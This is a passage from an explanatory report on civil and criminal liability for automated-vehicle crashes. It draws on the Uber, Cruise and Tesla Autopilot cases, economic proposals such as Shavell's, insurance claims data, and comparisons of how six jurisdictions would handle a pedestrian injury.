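The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact (Smart Cities Dive gives the same figure). Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid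 reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Video from inside the car showed Vasquez repeatedly looking down towards the centre console. Fortune (2019) reported that she had been watching a video on a mobile device. She said she was only listening to it and was checking work messages.

Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, and its testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing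 and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

The Yavapai County prosecutor took the case because the local office had worked with Uber on a road safety campaign. In March 2019 she announced that there was no basis for charging the company. She gave little explanation in her public letter. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

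Vasquez was clearly at fault, because a driver watching the road would have had more than five seconds to brake. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona law journal article, questions whether anyone can be expected to respond instantly when a system fails. That argument is stronger as a case against Uber than as a defense of Vasquez, because people monitoring a machine that rarely fails tend to lose concentration, and a company that relies on them can foresee it. Uber had previously put a second person in the car, which was an affordable precaution. These facts would make a strong negligence claim against the company.

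It is less clear that Uber's conduct would have made a strong criminal case. The evidence against Vasquez was a video of her looking away from the road, whereas the evidence against Uber was a series of decisions about staffing, braking delays and pedestrian detection, probably made by different people. Each decision was easier to defend on its own, and a prosecutor would have had to show that together they were grossly careless and that someone was responsible for the combination.

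### Cruise's crash in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian with no safety driver in the car. A human driver in another car had first hit her as she crossed against the signal, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

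The human driver was the main cause of the first impact. Koopman (2024) argues that the robotaxi also drove negligently, because it accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk when it was easy to predict that the other car would hit her. Fault for dragging the pedestrian is easier to assign, because a careful human who had just hit someone would have stayed where they were until they knew where that person was. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

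Cruise then made things much worse by failing to fully disclose the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it by the following morning, the law firm Quinn Emanuel later found in a review commissioned by Cruise. The company's press statements described the first impact and the braking but not the dragging. In meetings with officials, staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event without pointing out the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. A written report to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, also omitted the dragging. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators in the meetings.

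California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The state's utilities regulator later imposed a $112,500 penalty, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in return for a deferred prosecution. The chief executive had resigned a year earlier and the company had dismissed nine other executives, but prosecutors announced no charges against any of them. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

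The criminal case was about the company's report, not the driving. This made it much easier to bring, because prosecutors only had to compare what the company knew with what it wrote. They didn't need to show which engineer was responsible for the pull-over manoeuvre or whether the error amounted to gross negligence. The fines were small for a company of that size, and losing its permits did far more damage.

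Together the cases suggest that prosecutors charge whoever is easiest to connect with the harm. In Tempe that was the person in the driver's seat. Once companies remove that person, prosecutors may have no individual they can easily charge for the driving itself.

### Whether developers and executives should face prosecution

Ordinary criminal law already allows some prosecutions. Singh and Singh (2025), in *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a model in which a person who uses a machine to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had committed it themselves. That model applies to someone who programs a car to run people over, but to hardly any real crashes. A second model covers developers who should have foreseen the crime as a natural consequence of their work, which is closer to what happened at Uber. US law can also make a company guilty through the acts of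 its employees, but Mukherjee and Chang note that legal scholars still disagree about whether fines deter companies.

The main argument for charging individuals is that fines fall on shareholders, who didn't make the decision. An executive who cuts safety staff to save money may treat a possible fine as a business cost, but not a possible prison sentence. Another argument is that the outcome in Tempe was unfair, because the only person convicted was a low-level employee working within a system her managers had designed.

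The arguments against prosecuting individuals are strongest for ordinary engineers. Hundreds of people may work on a driving system, and an error may come from how their work fits together, even if nobody was careless. Even a very safe fleet will eventually kill someone, so prosecuting after each death would punish people for bad luck. Engineers who fear prosecution may also stop writing down their doubts, and investigators would lose evidence they need. This last argument is weaker for executives, who can decide not to release a car.

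British law is narrower and focuses on safety information. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company responsible for automated vehicles commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information or withholds information it must provide. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the information would have revealed a higher risk of a certain kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A manager the company nominated as responsible for the information also commits the basic offence, unless they took all reasonable precautions. So does a senior manager who agreed to the offence or knowingly allowed it.

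These rules would have covered Cruise's false report, but the 14-year maximum probably would not have applied, because the report came after the woman was injured. They would apply more fully to the junction crash if the maker had hidden test results showing that its cars braked late for people stepping out from behind vans. If the maker had reported the results honestly and the government had approved the car anyway, the maker would not have committed this offence, however badly the pedestrian was hurt. The rules protect engineers who make honest mistakes, but they also leave out an executive who openly takes a reckless risk. To prosecute that executive, prosecutors would still need the general law on gross negligence, with the difficulties they faced in Tempe.

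## Liability without fault

An injured person can be compensated in three ways without proving that anyone was careless. She can claim against the manufacturer for a defective product, against the keeper for running the vehicle, or against an insurer that pays first and recovers the money later.

| Route | What the injured person must prove | Who pays her | What the payer can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
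| Product liability | A defect, an injury, and that the defect caused it | The maker | Claim against a supplier of the defective part |
| Keeper's liability | That the running of the vehicle injured her | The keeper, usually through an insurer | Claim against the maker, if it can prove a defect |
| Insurer pays first | That the car was driving itself and caused the injury | The insurer | Claim against the maker or anyone else at fault, with the burden of proof |

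In the junction crash, the pedestrian could establish keeper's liability with her medical bills and evidence that the car hit her. The reason the car braked late would not matter. Critics object that a private owner may have to pay for harm caused by software they could neither inspect nor change. Defenders answer that the owner benefits from the car and can insure it. Countries differ in whether they have such a rule and in how much the keeper can owe.

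If an insurer pays the injured person first, it then has to prove a defect to recover the money from the maker. It has experts and sees many similar crashes, so it is better placed to win than a single injured person. If it can't prove a defect, it has to absorb the loss and raise its premiums. Small claims may not be worth pursuing, so a maker could escape paying for a flaw that causes hundreds of minor crashes.

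### Two tests of a defective design

Product liability is strictest when a car differs from its maker's own design, for example because a worker fitted a sensor badly. The maker is then liable however careful its checks were. Software rarely has defects of this kind, because every car receives the same copy. Disputes about driving software are therefore nearly always about its design, which courts assess with two main tests.

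Under the *consumer expectation test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the *risk-benefit test*, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. American courts that use the risk-benefit test usually require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the harm at an acceptable cost. The test is very close to Learned Hand's test of negligence, except that it applies to the product and not the maker's behaviour.

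The expectation test works well for brakes that fail but less well for driving software, because people have no settled idea of how much a driverless car should slow down beside a parked van. Advertising may also have raised their expectations above what the system can do. The pedestrian is not a consumer of the car, and may not have known that nobody was driving it.

The risk-benefit test is hard to apply for a different reason, because a system trained on millions of examples has no single part that an engineer could replace and price, as they could with a weak bolt. An expert might suggest different training data or a lower threshold for braking, but would then have to show that the change would have prevented this crash without causing others. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe, for instance, was meant to avoid false alarms, which can injure people by causing needless hard braking.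 Testing a proposed change properly takes the maker's simulator and data. The next version of the software may be the best evidence that a safer design was possible, but US federal courts generally don't admit later improvements as proof of a defect, so as not to discourage repairs.

Neither test settles the junction crash. With the figures used earlier, a car that doesn't slow down beside vans fails the risk-benefit test, but it would pass if hidden pedestrians were ten times rarer. A jury applying the expectation test could reasonably think either that people expect a driverless car to stop or that nobody expects a car to stop for someone it can't see.

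### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) rewrites product liability law to account for software. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, it covers only products that makers start selling, or that enter service, after 9 December 2026. Cars sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, so European courts will apply both sets of rules for years.

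Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This version of the expectation test depends on what people are entitled to expect, not on what they actually expect. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses, whether it can keep learning after sale, and how well it resists cyberattacks.

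Software counts as a product, whether it is built into the car, downloaded later or run on a distant server. The pedestrian could therefore sue the software supplier as well as the carmaker. Free software developed outside any business is exempt. Plain information is not a product, which matters for road data.

Under the 1985 law, a maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence if the defect came from an update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A maker that knew its cars braked late near vans, and had a fix but did not send it out, could not rely on the cars having met the standards that applied when they were sold. However, releasing a better version does not by itself make the older one defective.

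The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she gets help. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- She shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
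- She shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

A car that drives into somebody in plain view looks like an obvious malfunction, but in the junction crash the van hid the pedestrian, so she would need the disclosed logs to establish how soon the car detected her. If the logs showed a one-second delay where other systems react in 0.3 seconds, she could argue that a defect was likely, and the maker would have to explain the delay. The maker could also use a defence kept from the old law, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence might cover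 a very rare machine-learning failure, but it is unlikely to cover slow braking near parked vans.

These rules help only with claims about products. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims involving AI easier by giving claimants access to evidence and a presumption that the defendant's carelessness caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. An injured person therefore still has to rely on national negligence law if a fleet operator skips maintenance or a remote assistant gives a bad instruction.

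### Benavides v. Tesla

The most important American verdict so far concerned a level 2 system and a driver who was plainly at fault. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

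Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. That defence had worked in 2023, when a jury cleared Autopilot after Tesla said that the driver had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched the system on (Fortune, 2023). But Benavides was the first of these trials in which the victim was a bystander, who had never agreed to any warning in the owner's manual.

The claimants accepted that McGee had been careless, but argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively and warned about it inadequately. They said that Autopilot worked on roads for which Tesla had not designed it and did too little to make sure the driver was watching, and that Tesla's publicity encouraged people to trust it too much. Judge Beth Bloom let the main defect claims go to a jury, in an opinion discussed in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

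In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It awarded compensatory damages of $59 million to Benavides's parents and $70 million to Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla owed its third of these sums, $19.5 million and $23.1 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing its total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of what it now owes, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

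More than four-fifths of the damages against Tesla are punitive and so depend on blame. Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the jury must have thought that Tesla had done something much worse than sell a defective product. Without the punitive damages, Tesla would have owed $42.6 million. The maker of a driverless car might owe more than that in a similar crash, because there would be no driver to bear two-thirds of the loss.

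In a 71-page motion, Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing among other things that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla took the case to a federal appeals court, where the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July. According to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), they want the court to cancel the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which they say is the limit in Florida law.

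The effect of that limit depends on whether the judges base it on Tesla's share of the compensatory award or on the full award. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would reduce the total to roughly $170 million. Three times the full award is $387 million, which would leave the $200 million unchanged. The appeal was still open in July.

Tesla has settled most similar cases. In September 2026 it settled one over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a parked fire truck in California in 2023, about 12 minutes after Autopilot was switched on. The judge had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and cleared the way for a jury trial, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Such settlements compensate the family but set no precedent for other courts.

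Well before the Benavides verdict, Marchant and Bazzi (2020) concluded in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that manufacturers were right to worry about how juries would treat them. The size of the award supports their conclusion, but the case is weaker evidence about driverless cars, because much of the argument against Tesla concerned what the company had led a human driver to believe.

### Shavell's proposal to pay damages to the state

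Product liability, even in its European form, requires a defect. A maker could instead be liable for every crash its cars cause, defective or not. The economist Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that this would do little for safety if the damages went to the victims.

Suppose two automated cars of different makes collide, each side loses 100,000 euros, and either maker could have prevented the crash for 150,000. Prevention is worthwhile, because the crash costs 200,000 in total. Under ordinary strict liability, however, each maker pays only for the damage to the other car, so neither has a financial reason to spend 150,000 to avoid paying 100,000.

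Shavell proposes that each maker pay that 100,000 to the state. Nobody compensates the owners, so each side also bears its own loss.

| Rule | What each side bears | Is it worth spending 150,000? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Its own loss of 100,000 | No |
| Strict liability to the other side | The other side's loss of 100,000 | No |
| Strict liability to the state | Its own loss, plus 100,000 paid to the state | Yes, if the other side does nothing |

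The maker and its customer count here as one party because the maker passes its liability costs on to the customer, in Shavell's model through a fee per mile. A customer who bears 200,000 per crash, partly through the fee and partly as an uninsured loss, will pay up to that much for a car that avoids the crash.

In general terms, a person who spends *x* on safety and travels *y* miles has an expected loss from crashes of

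*k* × *y* × *ŷ* × *q*(*x*, *x̂*) × *h*,

where *ŷ* and *x̂* are other people's mileage and spending on safety, *k* reflects how often cars meet, *q* is the probability that a meeting ends in a crash, and *h* is the loss to each side. The loss to society is the same expression with 2*h* in place of *h*. With no liability, or with ordinary strict liability, people respond to *h*, so they buy too little safety and also travel too much. Liability to the state makes them respond to 2*h*. A negligence rule does half the job, because makers meet the required standard but people still travel too much, as Weil's objection to Hand's test would suggest.

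The two makers in the example would not necessarily both act. Once one has prevented the crash, the other has nothing to gain, and if both acted they would spend 300,000 to save 200,000. Each may therefore wait for the other. If neither can predict what the other will do, the only equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy is for each to act a quarter of the time, so neither acts in 56% of cases. This is consistent with Shavell's proof, which shows that the best outcome is stable once people reach it, but not that they will reach it. Both makers would act if their precautions prevented different crashes.

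Several objections are more serious:

- *The victims get nothing from the other side.* Shavell's answer is that people can insure themselves against injury, more cheaply than by going to court. That is least convincing for someone who has no such insurance, and he accepts that many people see compensation as the main purpose of this part of the law.
- *Both sides gain by hiding a crash.* Shavell expects cars to record crashes electronically, and would make reporting compulsory. But Cruise had a recording of its car dragging a pedestrian and still left the dragging out of its report.
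- *Buyers may not know how safe a car is.* The claim that strict liability changes nothing assumes that they do, because without liability only informed buyers would push makers towards safer cars. If buyers can't tell, ordinary strict liability does improve safety.
- *One company may own both cars.* A fleet operator whose two robotaxis collide would pay both losses under ordinary strict liability, so it already faces the full 200,000. Under Shavell's rule, it and its passengers would together bear 400,000, which is too much. The fewer companies there are, the weaker the case for paying the state.

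The argument also has little bearing on crashes with pedestrians. In the junction crash almost all the harm falls on one person, so a maker that compensates her already pays the full 400,000 euros. Shavell himself thinks strict liability to the victim, reduced if she was careless, may work tolerably well where one side suffers most of the harm.

### Making the maker responsible for every injury

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two American law professors, propose compensating victims whether or not the vehicle was defective. Their plan appeared in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2019 and more briefly in Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*. Once about a quarter of registered vehicles were highly automated, makers would finance a fund that paid for bodily injuries arising from the operation of those vehicles. In return, injured people would give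 up the right to sue the makers.

Abraham and Rabin model their proposal on workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault and employees can't sue for negligence. They concede that the system has flaws, but point out that few people want to go back to lawsuits. Under their proposal, a pedestrian would have to prove only that an automated car's operation had injured her, which is far easier than proving a defect. She would probably receive less for pain and suffering than a sympathetic jury would award, and nobody could win punitive damages like those awarded in Benavides.

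Shavell and the two law professors disagree less than they seem to, because they concentrate on different crashes. The professors' plan would not improve incentives in the two-car collision Shavell analyses, because each maker would still face only half the loss. Shavell criticises earlier writers, including them, for missing this. The professors are mainly concerned with the injured pedestrian, whom Shavell's plan does not help.

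The harder question for Abraham and Rabin is where a maker's responsibility should end. In the Cruise crash, a human driver hit the pedestrian first. Making Cruise pay for all her injuries would be simple, but it would relieve that driver, who did most of the harm, of liability unless the fund could recover money from them. The plan's threshold of a quarter of all vehicles is also a long way off, so today's robotaxis would stay under existing law for years. Epstein (2019), in *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, doubts that a new regime is needed and argues that traditional rules encourage innovation.

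### What insurance claims say about the cost

How much liability without fault would cost a maker depends on how often people have a reason to claim. The best-known figures come from a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, which compared claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) still uses these figures as a starting point.

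| | Claims against Waymo | Per million miles | Compared with all human drivers | Compared with drivers of the newest cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 0.36 | 88% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 0.08 | 92% fewer | 90% fewer |

The last column is the stricter comparison because newer cars have features such as automatic emergency braking. The reductions imply that human drivers would have caused about 25 bodily injury claims over the same distance. Two claims is a small number, but luck can't explain the gap. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between about 70% and 99%.

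Even if every bodily injury claim cost 400,000 euros, as in the junction crash, two claims over 25.3 million miles would come to about 3 cents a mile. The same calculation gives about 40 cents a mile for human drivers. A company with this record could afford strict liability, and might gain from it if its competitors' cars were less safe.

That estimate is probably too low, because people made these claims under existing law, which requires them to prove carelessness or a defect. Without that requirement, more people would claim, including some hurt in crashes that the robotaxi could not have avoided. The number of claims also depends on how willing people are to make them, and the cameras on Waymo's cars may discourage weak claims.

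A newer independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, counted crashes instead of claims over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, including only those that a person would typically report to the police. The rate was 68% lower than for human drivers, and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. By city, it was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

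Neither study covers the rest of the industry. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that such comparisons are possible only for companies that publish their mileage, which is why IIHS could not calculate a rate for Cruise or Zoox. Waymo's figures are not a sound basis for judging another maker's risk.

Insurers can't simply extend Waymo's own record either. Jang notes that more than 90% of the 116 million miles in his data come from three metropolitan areas, and that each software release may change the risk overnight. Insurers usually deal with thin data by giving a group's own record a weight of

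*Z* = *w* / (*w* + *K*),

where *w* is the amount of experience and *K* is larger when results are noisy or groups differ little from one another. The rest of the weight goes to the average of all groups. For the four cities, Jang calculates weights between 0.12 and 0.46, so even in the city with the most informative record, an insurer should rely more on the overall average than on local experience. In a new city the weight on local experience starts at zero, and the insurer has to judge which of the existing cities the new one most resembles.

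## How one crash is decided in different countries

Each country combines negligence, keeper's liability, insurance and product liability in its own way. The junction crash shows what an injured person would get under each combination. The facts stay the same. Nobody is in the driver's seat, and the pedestrian's injuries cost 400,000 euros. The example also assumes that one company runs the car as a taxi and another made it, to make clear who settles with whom afterwards. If the car committed a traffic offence, it was probably driving too fast for the distance visible ahead.

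### Germany

According to the US Library of Congress (2021), Germany amended its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), in June 2017 to let drivers hand control to an automated system on public roads. A 2021 amendment allowed level 4 vehicles to run without a driver in officially approved areas. Neither amendment changed the basic rule on compensation, keeper's liability.

The pedestrian therefore has to prove only that the car's operation injured her and how much the injury cost. She can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The keeper can avoid liability by showing force majeure, but *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that a technical defect or an error by the automation does not normally qualify. Both are part of the ordinary risk of running a vehicle. If the pedestrian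 was careless, she receives less.

The keeper's liability for all the deaths and injuries in one crash is capped at 10 million euros if automated driving caused them, twice the usual 5 million. A claim for 400,000 euros is far below that. But if a driverless bus injured 30 people as badly, their claims would total 12 million euros and each person would receive about 333,000 from the keeper. They could seek the rest from anyone they could prove careless, or from the maker if the bus was defective, because the cap applies only to claims under the Act.

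German law also helps the pedestrian with evidence. The keeper of a level 4 vehicle must store 13 kinds of data when a crash happens, including the car's position, speed, software version and any commands it received from outside. People who need the data for a claim arising from the crash can demand it from the keeper. The pedestrian hardly needs it to get compensation from the keeper, but it would help her in a claim against the maker.

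Every level 4 car also needs a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the system off remotely and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes when it is stuck. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly. To win damages from the supervisor, the pedestrian would have to prove that the supervisor neglected a duty, such as responding to a warning signal. In the junction crash the car sent no request for help, so the supervisor is probably not to blame.

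At level 3, by contrast, the person who switches the system on is still legally the driver, and a driver has to disprove fault to avoid paying. The Act allows level 3 users to look away from the road, so they could usually show they were not at fault if the system had not asked them to take over and nothing was obviously wrong.

It is less clear who would answer for driving too fast, because there is no driver to fine. The Act provides for fines of up to 2,000 euros for breaches of certain operating rules, but these rules cover the duties of the people and companies involved, not individual instances of bad driving by the software. As a stronger sanction, the authorities can withdraw the car's operating licence, and an appeal does not suspend the withdrawal.

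The keeper's insurer bears the 400,000 euros unless it can recover the money from the maker. The parliament's researchers report that such claims often fail because software errors are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. They still rate Germany's liability law as one of the most modern for automated driving. Germany has little experience with the law, though, because no vehicle there had a level 4 operating licence in late April 2026.

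### Great Britain

In Britain the pedestrian would claim from the car's insurer. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, in force since April 2021, the insurer is liable when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the policy can't exclude her claim. Damages are capped for property but not for injury.

She has to prove that the car was driving itself and that it caused the accident. The Act covers accidents that the car only partly caused, but otherwise leaves the meaning of "caused" to the courts. If she came into view 18 metres ahead and the car reacted slowly, she should win easily. If she stepped out 10 metres ahead and the car braked perfectly, the insurer could argue that the car did not cause the accident. That argument would do little to help a German keeper, because in Germany it is enough that the injury arose from the car's operation.

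If she was careless, the court reduces her award. To do this, it has to weigh her fault against someone else's, so the Act lets the court treat the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault.

The insurer can then claim from anyone else who would have been liable to the pedestrian, such as a maker whose car was defective. It may not profit from this, so if it had settled with her for 300,000 euros and recovered 350,000 from the maker, it would owe her the extra 50,000. It can also recover from an owner who knew about a safety-critical software update and did not install it, if the policy provides for this, but it still has to pay the pedestrian first. It may refuse to pay for that owner's own injuries.

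These rules apply only to vehicles officially listed as able to drive themselves safely. If the car was not listed, the pedestrian would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim, and there would be no human driver to sue.

The rules on traffic offences are newer and will probably not take full effect until 2027, the government's target according to a policy tracker by Carrilho. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle travels with nobody in charge, it also needs a licensed operator. After the junction crash, the regulator could fine the responsible company, order it to correct the problem or make amends, or suspend its authorisation.

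If somebody had been in the driver's seat as the user-in-charge, they would normally be safe from prosecution for how the car drove. The protection has limits besides the takeover period described earlier. It does not cover the user's own condition, so a drunk user could still be guilty of drink-driving. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or parking offences by a user who chooses to walk away from the car. Users lose the protection if they tamper with the car so that the system runs where the government has not authorised it.

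### California and Tennessee

The United States has no federal law on who pays after an automated vehicle crash. According to Greenberg Traurig, state law on negligence and defective products applies instead. The pedestrian would probably sue the taxi company, the carmaker and the software developer together, and she would have to prove that at least one of them was careless or that the car was defective. Nobody has to pay her before the case is resolved, so she may depend on her own health insurance for years.

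Since 1 July 2026, a California law known as AB 1777 has let police issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to the manufacturer or operator when a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself. The state considers these notices when it decides on permits. Before the law took effect, an officer who saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn had nobody to ticket. A notice might help the pedestrian show that the car was driving badly, but the law gives her no new right to damages. California also requires companies testing driverless cars to carry at least $5 million of insurance, so there should be money to pay her if she wins.

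In Tennessee, by contrast, the automated system itself counts as the driver or operator if it is fully engaged and somebody is using it reasonably, as its maker instructs, according to *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* (2026). This rule helps an owner who was asleep in the back. The pedestrian can't collect damages from software, which has no money, so her claim still depends on product liability and the ordinary law of negligence.

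If she was careless, she could be worse off in Tennessee than in California. Tennessee is one of the states that give nothing to a claimant who is at least half to blame, while California has no such cut-off. Tennessee also limits damages for pain and suffering, usually to $750,000, but not damages for medical bills or lost earnings.

Congress is not close to replacing these state rules. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which Representative Robert Latta introduced in February, would require manufacturers to submit safety cases and would override state bans that conflict with federal law. It would not create liability rules or protect companies that meet its requirements from lawsuits. It passed a subcommittee by 12 votes to 11, but in May it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

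New federal safety rules could affect the evidence in a US lawsuit. NHTSA plans to define the driving skills an automated vehicle must have and set tests for them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Officials want to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the rules included a test with a pedestrian behind a parked van, failing it would be strong evidence against the maker. Passing it would help the maker but would probably not defeat the claim, because federal law generally allows state lawsuits over vehicles that meet safety standards.

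### China

China has national rules for road crashes but none specifically on who pays when an automated car crashes. Under its general traffic law, the compulsory insurer pays first, up to a limit far below 400,000 euros. The vehicle's side then pays the rest if the pedestrian did nothing wrong, less if she was careless, and no more than a tenth if the vehicle's side was not at fault.

Cities have specified who counts as "the vehicle's side". *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*, by Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues, describes rules that Shenzhen adopted in 2022. Under these rules, when the vehicle is at fault, the driver pays if there is one. If the car is driverless, its owner or manager pays, and can then claim from the manufacturer if the car was defective. In the junction crash, the owner or manager is the taxi company. Shenzhen's traffic police would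 also direct any penalty to the company.

Other cities have different rules. Beijing's rules depend on whether the automated system was on, while Wuhan and Shanghai's Pudong district tend to make the company responsible when nobody is in the car. The pedestrian would probably have a claim against the taxi company in any of these places, but a person in the driver's seat of a level 3 car could face quite different results depending on the city.

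A draft national traffic law in China would make the carmaker responsible for crashes and traffic violations while a level 3 system is active, according to *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026). This would reverse Shenzhen's approach, under which the driver pays first. The law was still a draft in late August 2026. The change would matter more to level 3 users than to the pedestrian in the junction crash, where there is no driver to relieve of responsibility.

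### Japan

Under Japan's revised Road Traffic Act, a company that runs driverless vehicles must monitor them remotely and respond to emergencies. The 2026 comparative study describes the company as primarily liable for accidents, so the company would be responsible if it failed to supervise the car properly.

Compensation comes under a separate, older law that also applies to human-driven cars. The person or company that runs a car for its own benefit has to pay for injuries unless it can prove that nobody on its side was careless, that the victim or someone else was at fault, and that the car had no defect or malfunction. The pedestrian can claim part of her loss directly from the compulsory insurer, whose payments are capped below 400,000 euros, and the rest from the taxi company.

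The third condition is the hardest for the company because, to avoid paying, it would have to show that software it didn't make worked properly. If it can't, it pays and then has to prove a defect to recover the money from the maker. The company could therefore lose both arguments if the evidence is unclear.

### The outcomes compared

| | Whom she claims from first | What she must prove | Who finally bears the cost | Cap on injury damages | Who answers for a traffic offence |
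|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The keeper or its insurer | The car's operation injured her | The insurer, or the maker if the insurer proves a defect | 10 million euros per crash | No driver to fine, but the car can lose its licence |
| Great Britain | The car's insurer | The car was driving itself and caused the accident | The insurer, or anyone it proves liable | None | The authorised self-driving entity, once the 2024 Act is fully in force |
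| California | The taxi company, the maker or both | Carelessness or a defect | Whichever companies the court holds liable | None in general | The maker or operator, through a police notice |
| Tennessee | The taxi company, the maker or both | Carelessness or a defect | Whichever companies the court holds liable | Usually $750,000 for pain and suffering | Unclear, because the system counts as the driver |
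| China (Shenzhen) | The compulsory insurer, then the car's owner or manager | The car injured her; fault affects the amount | The owner or manager, or the maker if the car was defective | None, but compulsory insurance is limited | The owner or manager |
| Japan | The compulsory insurer, then the operator | The car's operation injured her | The operator, or the maker if the car was defective | None, but compulsory insurance is limited | The operator |

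### Differences that matter to the pedestrian

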